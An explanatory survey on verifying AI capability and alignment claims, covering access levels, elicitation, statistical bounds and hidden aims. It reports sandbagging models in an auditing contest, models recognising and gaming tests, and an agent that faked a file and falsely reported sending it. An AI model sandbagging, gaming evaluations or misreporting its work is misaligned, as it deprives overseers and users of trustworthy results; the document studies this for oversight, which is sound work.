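# Verifying what AI systems can do and what they aim at, and how secrecy about AI development limits it

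## What it means to verify a claim about an AI system

AI verification means checking whether a particular statement about an AI system or its development is true. Developers make many such statements, for example that a new model cannot help an amateur build a biological weapon, or that customers are using the same model that outside experts tested. Governments may come to make them to each other if they promise to limit how much computing power goes into training. The people who have to rely on these statements usually cannot see the model, the data or the data centre behind them. Research on how to help them is recent, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found only a handful of papers from 2023 to 2025 that dealt explicitly with verifying the most advanced AI.

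### How developers make a model, and who holds what

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights are set through training rather than written by programmers, in stages that the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes. Developers first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data. During pre-training, software runs this data through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, either with further examples or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Anyone who has the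 resulting file of weights and enough chips can run the model, which engineers call inference.

Customers rarely use an AI model by itself. The developer adds other software, such as filters that block harmful requests, standing instructions (the system prompt), web access, and tools that let the model act on its own. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window and other components. Developers keep adjusting both after release.

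The developer has nearly everything: the data, training code, weights and records. If it rents its chips, the company that owns them at least knows how many it rented out and for how long. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a business that builds a product on someone else's model typically has usage logs, prompts and traces of what the system did, but not the weights or training data. An outside regulator usually starts with only the system's inputs and outputs. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but they cannot tell from the weights how much computing power went into producing them. Outsiders know least about models that companies use only internally.

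### How verification differs from evaluation, transparency and trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it. Suppose a developer reports that its model correctly answers 30 percent of the questions on a hard virology test. Giving the model the test is evaluation. Verifying the report means finding out whether this model, and not a weaker related one, took the test, whether the developer ran the test as described, and whether it left out runs with less welcome results.

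Whether a developer followed a technical rule is a separate question from whether the rule addresses the risk that worries people, and a verifier may be able to answer either one without the other. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier could have a perfect set of tests but be unable to run them confidentially, or not know about hidden models that should be tested. A verifier could also establish with certainty that a model scored 30 percent on a test that is a poor guide to danger.

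Brundage and colleagues use "transparency" to mean publishing information to everyone. From a published figure for training compute (the number of operations used in training), readers learn what the developer claims but not whether the figure is right. Publication still helps a verifier by providing a definite claim to check. If a company says only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system", an example from Brundage and colleagues, there is little to verify.

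To trust a statement is to accept it because of who made it. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, written after Anthropic limited early access to its Mythos model, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University objects to relying on trust. When someone certifies such a model as safe, Dong argues, outsiders can hardly tell whether the developer made the assessment alone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also holds that developers' reports about themselves do not remove the need for outside verification.

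No method removes trust entirely, because a verifier who stops relying on a developer's word will rely instead on a measuring device, a piece of code or an auditor. The more realistic definition is therefore probably the one in Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which says that verification mechanisms give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations.

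### Provers, verifiers and two kinds of error

In the literature, the prover is the party that makes the claim and holds the secrets, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. Baker and colleagues take the terms from computer security, where they go back to the 1980s. The prover may be a company or a state, and two states that sign an agreement would each be both prover and verifier.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the prover sincerely wants to demonstrate compliance but also looks for ways around the checks, and will cheat if it can get away with it. This assumption may be unfair to many developers, but a method that works only on honest provers gives the verifier little more assurance than trusting them would.

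A verifier can accuse a prover who told the truth (a false alarm) or accept a false claim (a missed violation). In some settings, the probability of each error has a mathematical limit. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a paper on language models that question one another, gives the standard guarantees for an interactive proof, in which the verifier challenges the prover over *T* rounds. If a false claim has at most probability *q* of passing any one round, it has at most probability *q*<sup>*T*</sup> of passing all of them. When *q* is one half, the chance that a false claim passes ten rounds is at most 1 in 1,024. Similarly, the chance that the verifier rejects an honest prover is at most *p*<sup>*T*</sup>, where *p* is the probability of a challenge in each round.

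These bounds depend on a verifier who can tell a valid answer from a faulty one in the time they are willing to spend. Each round must also be a new chance to catch the lie, so asking someone with a rehearsed answer the same question ten times does not count as ten rounds.

Most checks on AI systems come with no such guarantee, and the verifier has to trade false alarms against missed violations. If a method wrongly flags 1 percent of honest training runs, and a verifier applies it to 1,000 runs of which only one broke a limit, it will flag about ten honest runs along with, at best, the one that broke the limit. Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but lets small violations through. Baker and colleagues expect this difficulty wherever a method relies on random samples or approximate measurements, since a small violation can look like statistical noise.

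How many missed violations are tolerable depends on the stakes. Harack and colleagues compare two arms treaties. States agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after solving the problem of verification, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Agreements on AI may well resemble the chemical case, because states could attach great military value to AI.

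### Five kinds of claim and the evidence for each

Harack and colleagues call a claim verifiable in theory if its truth or falsity would produce evidence that could reach the verifier. To verify it in practice, the verifier must also be able to collect that evidence on terms the prover will accept. Many AI policy goals are too vague to be verifiable even in theory, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats turning them into concrete, checkable claims as a separate task. Most of what outsiders want to know falls into five categories.

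A developer might claim that its model has a certain ability, such as finding a security flaw in a widely used web browser. The developer can show this with a demonstration, and Harack and colleagues consider this case trivial. Verification is slightly harder if the developer has a motive to exaggerate. The verifier should then choose the problem, so that the answer cannot come from the training data, and make sure that no human expert is secretly helping.

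One kind of claim is that a model lacks an ability, for example that it cannot guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. A failed attempt is weak evidence for this, because the tester may not have tried hard enough to draw out the model's best performance (elicitation), or the model may have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). Stronger evidence would be a long record of failures under varied and determined attempts, including attempts on versions without the usual safety training. Harack and colleagues make the general point that one demonstration can prove that something exists, while confidence that it does not exist takes a lot of evidence of different kinds. If a test overlooks the ability (a false negative), the verifier accepts a false claim and misses a violation.

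A verifier might want to check the claim that a model pursues no goal that it conceals from its developer. Harack and colleagues leave agreements about beliefs and intentions alone out of their study because nobody can observe them. A model is in one way easier to examine than a government, since a verifier with permission can copy it, put it through thousands of staged situations and record its internal activity. The evidence would include how the model behaves when it appears to treat a situation as unmonitored, what it writes while reasoning, and any internal patterns that go with deception, but these would show its aims only indirectly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judged in 2025 that techniques for reading a model's inner workings were inadequate for reliably verifying those workings to other parties. A narrower claim, such as "in these 10,000 staged situations the model never tried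 to disable its monitoring", is much easier to check but correspondingly less reassuring.

*The model is the one that was tested.* A regulator may want to know whether the model now answering customers is the one that evaluators examined in March. Claims about abilities and aims depend on this one, because a test result applies only to the model that was tested. A verifier could check the weights on the developer's servers against a commitment, a short code published at the time of the test that binds the developer to one particular file. Failing that, the verifier could compare the statistical pattern of outputs. Even if the weights are identical, the developer may have changed the system prompt or added tools. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that surrounding software can alter performance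 significantly even when the model stays the same. Anyone who claims that the model is the same therefore has to specify whether the claim covers only the model or the whole system.

A developer may claim that it trained a model within stated limits, such as a maximum number of operations or a ban on certain data. The evidence comes from traces of training, such as chip logs, power use and intermediate copies of the weights, and from repeating parts of the calculation to see whether the results agree. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) examines how to verify a related claim, that no undeclared work ran in a data centre. The verifier records a short code and a time for all traffic in and out of the building. The prover must later show, on request, that its declared work corresponds to that traffic.

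This deals with one building, but the prover may have another that the verifier does not know about. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking the declared uses of computing power from checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second is difficult because it means proving an absence. The finite supply of chips helps somewhat. Harack and colleagues argue that the more computing power a prover has accounted for, the less it has left for secret uses, unless it has also made chips in secret.

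### What the verifier is allowed to see

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on access. Charnock and colleagues divide access to the model itself into three levels.

| Access | What the verifier can do | What this makes possible | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Finding abilities and weaknesses that show up in answers | Covers only a sliver of possible inputs; unreliable for finding hidden triggers |
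| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind each word and some internal activity; retrain the model on chosen data | Better estimates of performance; drawing out dormant abilities | Can reveal the model's size and design |
| White-box | See and change all internal activity; retrain the model towards any chosen objective | Searching inside the model for signs of deception or concealed ability | Greatest risk that someone reconstructs or steals the model |

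A verifier can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the model, by working on the developer's premises or by sending instructions to servers that the developer controls.

Authors define the levels of access differently, especially the middle level, grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues count access to the model's written reasoning as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses "grey-box" to mean access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and settings, but not to the model's internals. A statement that evaluators had grey-box access therefore means little without a list of what they saw.

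Some questions can't be answered from a model's weights, such as how many other models the company trained or whether a manager dropped an unfavourable result. To answer them, a verifier needs access to documents and people. Brundage and colleagues list records of computing use, minutes of board meetings, internal incident reports, interviews with executives and engineers, and even casual conversations with staff. The depth of this access varies as much as access to the model does. Charnock and colleagues report a shallow example, in which OpenAI assured the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful context, but METR had to take it on trust. With the deepest access, a developer would hand over full internal reports and transcripts.

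Even then, a verifier has examined only what the prover produced. Brundage and colleagues think it is very difficult to show that nothing important is missing, because a small act, such as carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, can have large consequences and leave few signs.

### What makes a verification method immature

Researchers often call verification methods immature, but they mean different things by it. Sometimes they mean that a method works only on models far smaller than the leading ones. Brundage and colleagues give the example of PySyft, software that has been combined with sealed hardware to evaluate a small language model while each side kept its secrets. They judge that such techniques need to become significantly more efficient before anyone can use them on leading models. Sometimes researchers mean that a method takes too much computation to be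 practical at scale. This is still true of zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier of a claim without revealing anything else, although the mathematics behind them is well understood.

A method may also be untested against a prover who cheats. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they survey do not exist yet or have not been stress-tested, and they expect that a determined state could get around the hardware-based ones until research advances substantially. A successful demonstration with a cooperative company does little to show that a method can withstand cheating. Testing that requires a skilled team to try to forge the evidence.

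The last problem is that a verification method can depend on the trust it was supposed to replace. A chip's report of which software it is running will convince only those who trust the chip's manufacturer, and a rival state may not. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that several countries would have to jointly audit the hardware and software to check for backdoors.

Programmes that reward and protect whistleblowers need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them ready to implement. Their effectiveness is unclear, however, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 candidate verification mechanisms, from search warrants to reviews of training code, and warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable on closer inspection.

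Forecasts of when the harder methods will mature differ widely. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on the computations inside data centres, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates for verification built into hardware, which ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Meanwhile, regulators have begun to ask for assurances that require working methods. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of judging safety from behaviour alone, argues that people use weaker methods instead and routinely treat the results as more conclusive than they are.

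## Testing what a model can do, and showing what it cannot do

A model can do a task if it succeeds with at least one combination of prompt, tools and computing budget, so one success proves the ability. Proving that the model lacks the ability would require showing that it fails with every combination. Testers have time to try only a few, and however many failures they record, the model might still succeed with a combination they haven't tried.

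Safety decisions depend mostly on claims that a model cannot do something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that tests of dangerous abilities often determine which safety plans a developer uses. If the tests make a model look weaker than it is, the developer may release it with too few safeguards.

### Proving an ability while keeping the model secret

The clearest recent example of a proven ability comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, he released it as 17 million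 lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check every step.

Volunteers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had to establish. First, the formal statement had to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Second, the code had to compile, which dozens of people confirmed. Third, the theorem it proves had to be exactly the one in Mathlib, which two independent tools confirmed. Fourth, the proof had to be valid, and several separately written checking programs accepted it. Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, reports in *Verification files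 for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one of these programs checked the full proof in under 28 minutes.

The volunteers could check the result without access to Claude, its weights or its prompts, because a proof is very hard to find but comparatively easy to check, and nobody had published one that the model could have memorised. They ran the final checks on an inert copy of the proof in case the original code contained something malicious. A working attack on a web browser is also easy to check, because testers can run it and see what happens. A plan for a laboratory experiment is harder to check, because judging it requires expertise or running the experiment.

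The checks certify the theorem but don't show who or what found the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts. By contrast, most of the several hundred mathematical results that OpenAI released in October each came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what an expert mathematician and Claude can do together. To find out what Claude can do alone, a verifier would have to read the records of Alpöge's work with Claude, which Anthropic may not want to share, or give Claude a new problem and watch.

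### From failed tests to "the model cannot do this"

Now suppose a developer claims that its model cannot carry out some dangerous task, and offers as evidence that the model failed every test. To get from the failures to the claim, the developer needs four premises:

1. The tests cover the ability.
2. The testers' elicitation was good enough to bring out the model's best performance.
3. The model did not sandbag.
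4. Users will have no better tools, and no more compute, than the testers had.

If any of these is false, the model may have the ability despite failing every test. Recent evidence gives reasons to doubt each of them.

### Whether the tests cover the ability

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024, was for a long time the standard test of whether models can write software. Each problem consists of a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code as it was before the fix. The model changes the code, and an automatic grader runs checks that the model has not seen. Three human programmers vetted each problem.

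By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9 percent and was rising slowly. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the test, engineers audited 138 problems that an older OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 percent of them, about 82 problems or 16 percent of the whole test, had serious faults. Often the grader required a detail that the problem description never mentioned. In one case, it looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Counting such repairs as failures understates the models' ability to fix bugs.

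The audit also found the opposite flaw: models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, because the projects are public. Researchers call this contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, it used its knowledge of the project's later release notes in its written reasoning.

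Contamination makes a model look more able than it is, which is the safer error when the claim is that a model lacks an ability. But a score that mixes skill, memory and faulty grading is hard to use for any purpose. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page explaining how the research group runs the test, now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026 and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

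Even a fair grader may measure something narrower than the ability people care about. METR (2026) paid four maintainers of three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified to review code changes that had passed the benchmark's automatic grader. The maintainers would have rejected many of them, so the test was too easy to pass. A test of a dangerous ability could equally be too hard, for instance if it required a model to do alone what a real user would do with the model's help.

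### When the model knows more than its examiners

Grading gets harder as models overtake the people who write the tests. *TheoPhysEval* (Ramesh Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less. The paper tested five AI agents, each a model combined with software that lets it use tools. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the problems when it could search the web, at an average cost of under three dollars each.

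At first the model's score looked lower because the graders had marked several more of its answers wrong. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every one of these cases the model's answer was right.

The mistake was found because the problems had definite numerical answers and the specialists were willing to redo their calculations. Results from tests of dangerous abilities will often be harder to check. If a model proposes an unfamiliar route to a toxic chemical and an expert wrongly marks it as unworkable, nobody is likely to test the route in a laboratory. A verifier would then record a success as a failure, and this could happen more often the more the model knows that its examiners don't.

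A simpler problem is that strong models fail fewer tests. GPT-6 Astra failed only one physics problem, which the other four agents also failed and which Ramesh Chandra and colleagues say involved some play on the terms in the prompt. A developer can hardly base a claim of inability on one odd question. Once a model passes a test, someone has to write a harder one to find failures that could support such a claim.

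### How much performance the testers left undiscovered

A model's score depends heavily on the software around it. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, this software lets the model issue a command, see the result and decide what to do next, until it finishes or uses up its allowance of text. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software, raised the allowance and tested important models again. The same models scored significantly higher, so their earlier scores had understated what they could do.

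More tools do not always help a model, which makes it harder to know when elicitation is good enough. Ramesh Chandra and colleagues ran their physics problems once with web search and once without. The agent built on GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 21 problems with the web and 26 without it. Much of the gap came from a group of linked problems in which the agent made an early sign error and carried it through. Claude Opus 5.5 failed one problem with web access because it kept hitting its output length limit, then solved it without the web. A tester who had seen only the failed attempt might have concluded that the problem was too hard for the model.

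Results also depend on how the questions are worded, and the best wording differs between models. In *EvalDetectBench*, a study of whether models can recognise tests, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that questions that worked very well for one model could leave another performing little better than chance, so they searched for the best set of questions for each model separately. A tester who uses the same prompts for every model is likely to underestimate what some of them can do.

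### What 300 failures can establish

Statistics can turn a run of failures into an upper limit on how often a model succeeds. Let *p* be the probability that the model succeeds in any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

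*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its true success rate is 0.99 percent. At any higher rate, 300 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this bound.

Even a one percent success rate can matter, because someone who wants to misuse a model can try more than once. For test runs of different lengths in which every attempt failed, the table shows the upper limit on the success rate and the chance that a user would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts if the true rate were exactly at that limit.

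| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper limit on success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 9.5% |

1,000 attempts would cost less than $3,000 if each cost as much as one of the physics problems did for GPT-6 Astra. The user would still have to recognise the successful attempt among the failures. This is easy for software that either breaks into a computer or doesn't, and much harder for a recipe that has to be tested in a laboratory.

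The limit applies only to the prompt, tools and budget that the testers used. If they add a search engine or double the text allowance, the success rate may change, and the 300 failures cannot establish a limit on the new rate. The attempts must also be independent, because if a broken tool spoiled all 300, the testers have in effect made only one attempt.

If testers use 300 different problems instead of one, the limit applies to the model's average success rate over problems of that sort. Suppose the model always solves one rare type of problem, which makes up half a percent of the total, and fails at all the others. A random sample of 300 problems has a 22 percent chance of containing none of that type. The testers would then report no successes, even though the model could reliably do something dangerous.

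### Whether the model underperformed on purpose

All of these calculations assume that the model tries as hard in the test as it would elsewhere. Sandbagging breaks the assumption. It can be the model's own strategy, if a model that has learned to reason about its situation expects a good score to lead to restrictions. It can also be the developer's design, if the developer wants to sell a model that a regulator would otherwise hold back. (A developer could also submit a weaker model in place of the real one, but that is a question about the model's identity.)

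The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a contest to see whether testers could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Taylor and colleagues describe how one team prepared five models, two that sandbagged on some tests and three that were honest. Some of the honest models had odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, so that the testers could not treat every oddity as a sign of sandbagging. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which of five tests. The tests covered general reasoning, programming, science questions, computer security and noughts and crosses.

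In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple statistical tools for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified one model out of five correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90 percent for all three honest models. They also said they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers.

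The transcripts were little help because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones, Cedar counted the trombones as one and answered 8 instead of 11. Many small models make the same kind of mistake. The probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them. The testers did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

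For the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to bring back its hidden ability, and the testers changed their verdict. They also cleared one of the honest models. They had caught the other sandbagger, Oak, in the first phase, but became less suspicious of it because they ran out of time before training it on the computer-security test where it was underperforming. Their final score was two out of five, which Taylor and colleagues note is still worse than chance.

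The two teams later investigated together and found that one correct example from the relevant test restored full performance in both sandbaggers. It sometimes raised honest models' scores too, because they can also learn from an example. A jump in the score after training therefore does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

The contest involved only ten models, including five from an easier practice round, and one team of testers, which is too few to calculate a reliable error rate. Both sandbaggers in the main round were versions of the same open-weight model. People had trained them to underperform, so they were more like the product of a dishonest developer than a model that decides for itself to fail. A model that made that decision might be easier to catch if it wrote down its reasoning, or harder if it noticed the testers' methods and adapted to them. The rules also made the testers'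 job easier by barring the first team from training its models specifically to get past the probes. The result is probably best read as evidence that skilled testers with weeks of working time can fail, rather than as a measure of how often they would.

### Whether models can tell that they are being tested

A model that chooses to sandbag has to recognize when it is being tested, so researchers have tried to measure this ability, called evaluation awareness. The most thorough attempt in 2026 is EvalDetectBench. Li and colleagues collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether the exchange was meant to get a practical task done or to measure a model's performance. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

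The results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen record of real use. A model that guessed at random would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in the study each scored higher than the same company's older ones, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall. All three companies have since released stronger models, which are even better at recognising tests if the trend has continued.

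Some of the judging models' apparent skill at spotting tests may be sensitivity to writing style. Among conversations from real use, every judging model rated those written by Claude models as less test-like than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in these scores. Another weakness of the measurement is that the conversations came from public collections, which probably differ from a company's ordinary traffic.

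A deeper problem is that the method relies on the models to answer honestly. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, reasoning that a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But a model that hides its other abilities might hide this one too, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested the assumption.

Another approach is to count how often models mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's own documentation, that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9 percent of the transcripts from one of the company's tests. This is a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down.

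Evidence is mixed on whether a model that recognises a test behaves differently as a result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments. In some, researchers strengthened or weakened a model's awareness of being tested, which changed how safely it behaved, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, researchers added remarks about being tested to the written reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and the answers hardly changed. Much of this work concerns how safely models behave, so it bears more directly on hidden aims than on hidden abilities.

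Awareness of being tested can even raise a model's score. While working on BrowseComp, a test of web research, a Claude model guessed which test it was taking and used its research skills to get around it. *The Evaluation Differential* concludes that a test result holds only for conditions like those of the test. This limit also applies to the 300 failures. If a model can tell tests from real use, its success rate may differ between the two, and repeating the test will only give a more precise measure of its success rate in tests.

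### What later users will have

A claim that a model cannot do something can later prove false, even if the tests were sound, the elicitation was excellent and the model did its best, because users may have better tools and more compute than the testers did.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a staff member had told an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related problem by raising the proportion of the zeta function's zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. It may have been right about the techniques, but Alpöge released a proof just over three months later. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the difference was due to improvements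 in Claude and how much to months of expert guidance. Either explanation would make the August failure poor evidence that Claude could not prove the hypothesis.

Expert opinion would not have corrected the mistake. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records gave a 10 percent chance that by the end of 2026 anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, famous open questions that include the Riemann hypothesis.

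The assumption about later users is even weaker for an open-weight model. Anyone can retrain it and build new tools around it, and the developer cannot withdraw it if someone finds a better method. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can at least watch how people use it, limit their budgets and test it again.

### How failed tests can still support useful limits

Tests that a model fails can still be useful evidence. A regulator usually needs to know only that people with realistic skills and budgets are unlikely to get the model to do a task before the next round of testing, not that it could never do the task under any circumstances. Developers can support the more limited claim by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a small set of examples), leaving a safety margin and repeating the tests.

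Fine-tuning is the best available answer to sandbagging. In the UK contest, it was an unreliable way to catch sandbaggers because it also improved some honest models. But a verifier who wants an upper limit on a model's ability can use its score after training, whether or not the model was sandbagging before. Failure after training on correct examples is much better evidence of inability than failure when the model was simply asked. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now, but warn that models that sandbag for reasons of their own may resist it more than the ones in the contest did.

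The examples have to come from the task being tested. Training the sandbagging models on other tests, where they were not underperforming, did not restore their hidden abilities. This makes the most dangerous subjects harder to test. To find out whether a model can guide someone through making a nerve agent, testers may need correct instructions for making one, and they cannot rely on a harmless recipe instead. Where a model's knowledge exceeds that of its testers, there may be nobody who can write correct examples.

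A safety margin allows for elicitation methods that testers have not thought of yet. Suppose a developer believes that a model would become dangerous if it could complete half the steps of a procedure. The developer could add safeguards once the model completes a fifth of them. If better prompts and tools have never raised a score on similar tests by more than 15 percentage points, a gain of that size would take the model from 20 percent to 35, still well short of 50. Re-tests like Epoch AI's, which compare the same models' scores before and after an upgrade, are a good source for such figures. The margin is only as reliable as the assumption that future gains will resemble past ones, and the events of autumn 2026 in mathematics are a reason to make it wide.

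A claim that a model cannot do something can become outdated, so it should have a date on it. The developer should test again when it updates the model, when better tools appear or when running the model becomes much cheaper. Each round of tests should include some new problems, so that contamination and faulty grading do not build up unnoticed.

*The Evaluation Differential* proposes that testers publish a restricted claim instead of a bare score. For the example above, it might read, "In December 2026, after fine-tuning on 16 correct examples, the model failed all 300 attempts at this task with web search and a budget of two million words per attempt." This claim is much weaker than "the model cannot do this", but another team could repeat the test and disprove it.

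Such limits are more useful the further the model is from the dangerous level. If a small model fails badly even after fine-tuning, the remaining doubts hardly matter. But when a leading model nearly succeeds, modestly better tools could bring it to the dangerous level, so failed tests are a weak basis for releasing it without further safeguards. A verifier with only black-box access cannot fine-tune the model and has to trust that the developer did the training properly.

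## Checking whether a model has hidden aims

A model that can do something dangerous may never do it, so outsiders also want to know how it tends to behave and what it is trying to achieve. Researchers call these its alignment properties, which include honesty and willingness to be shut down. They are harder to demonstrate than abilities, which a single success can prove. A single true answer does not prove that a model is honest, because a dishonest model can also tell the truth.

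### Conduct, disposition and aim

People often treat three claims about alignment as one. The first is that a model behaved well in the situations where somebody watched it. The second is that it is disposed to behave well, including in situations nobody has tried. The third is that it has no hidden aim, meaning a goal it conceals from its developer or users.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared what nine models told users with logs of what the models had done. The models were given errands in simulated email, shopping and music apps and put under pressure, for instance with corrupted files or orders from a supposed superior. In one errand, the model had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One model told the user this. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's filename, emailed it and reported that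 it had sent the printable label. The second model got the higher score for completing the task.

An AI judge found misleading reports in 24.8 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and in none of the 472 Claude Opus 5 runs it could classify. The formula for repeated failures in the previous section puts the 95 percent upper limit on Claude's average rate at about 0.6 percent. This limit holds only if the judge was right, and only for errands like these. The logs do not show why the other models misled users, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately judged only the reports, not the intentions behind them.

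A model can also have a bad disposition without a hidden aim. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a simulated agent that has learned to cross a field of lava by following guardrails. The agent has no other goal, but it fails where the guardrails are missing. A model with a hidden aim, meanwhile, could behave well for years if it never gets the opportunity it needs.

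Researchers cannot always tell whether misleading behaviour involves an aim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares models with animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. Only the poker player deceives strategically, which is what people fear from a model with a hidden aim. To tell whether a model is more like the dog or the poker player, researchers have to change what its audience knows and see whether its behaviour changes.

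### Why a clean record cannot rule out a hidden aim

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behaviour alone cannot show that a model has no hidden aim. A model that suppresses a hidden aim whenever it is tested would produce the same test record as a model without one, so a verifier could not use the record to tell them apart. More tests of the same kind would not help, because both models would pass those too.

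Santos-Grueiro gives a mathematical version of this argument. It assumes that testers see behaviour in only a finite number of situations, that models can react to cues that distinguish tests from real use, and that two possible models act alike in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. Any given test record is then as probable from one model as from the other, so no way of reading the record can tell the two models apart better than guessing.

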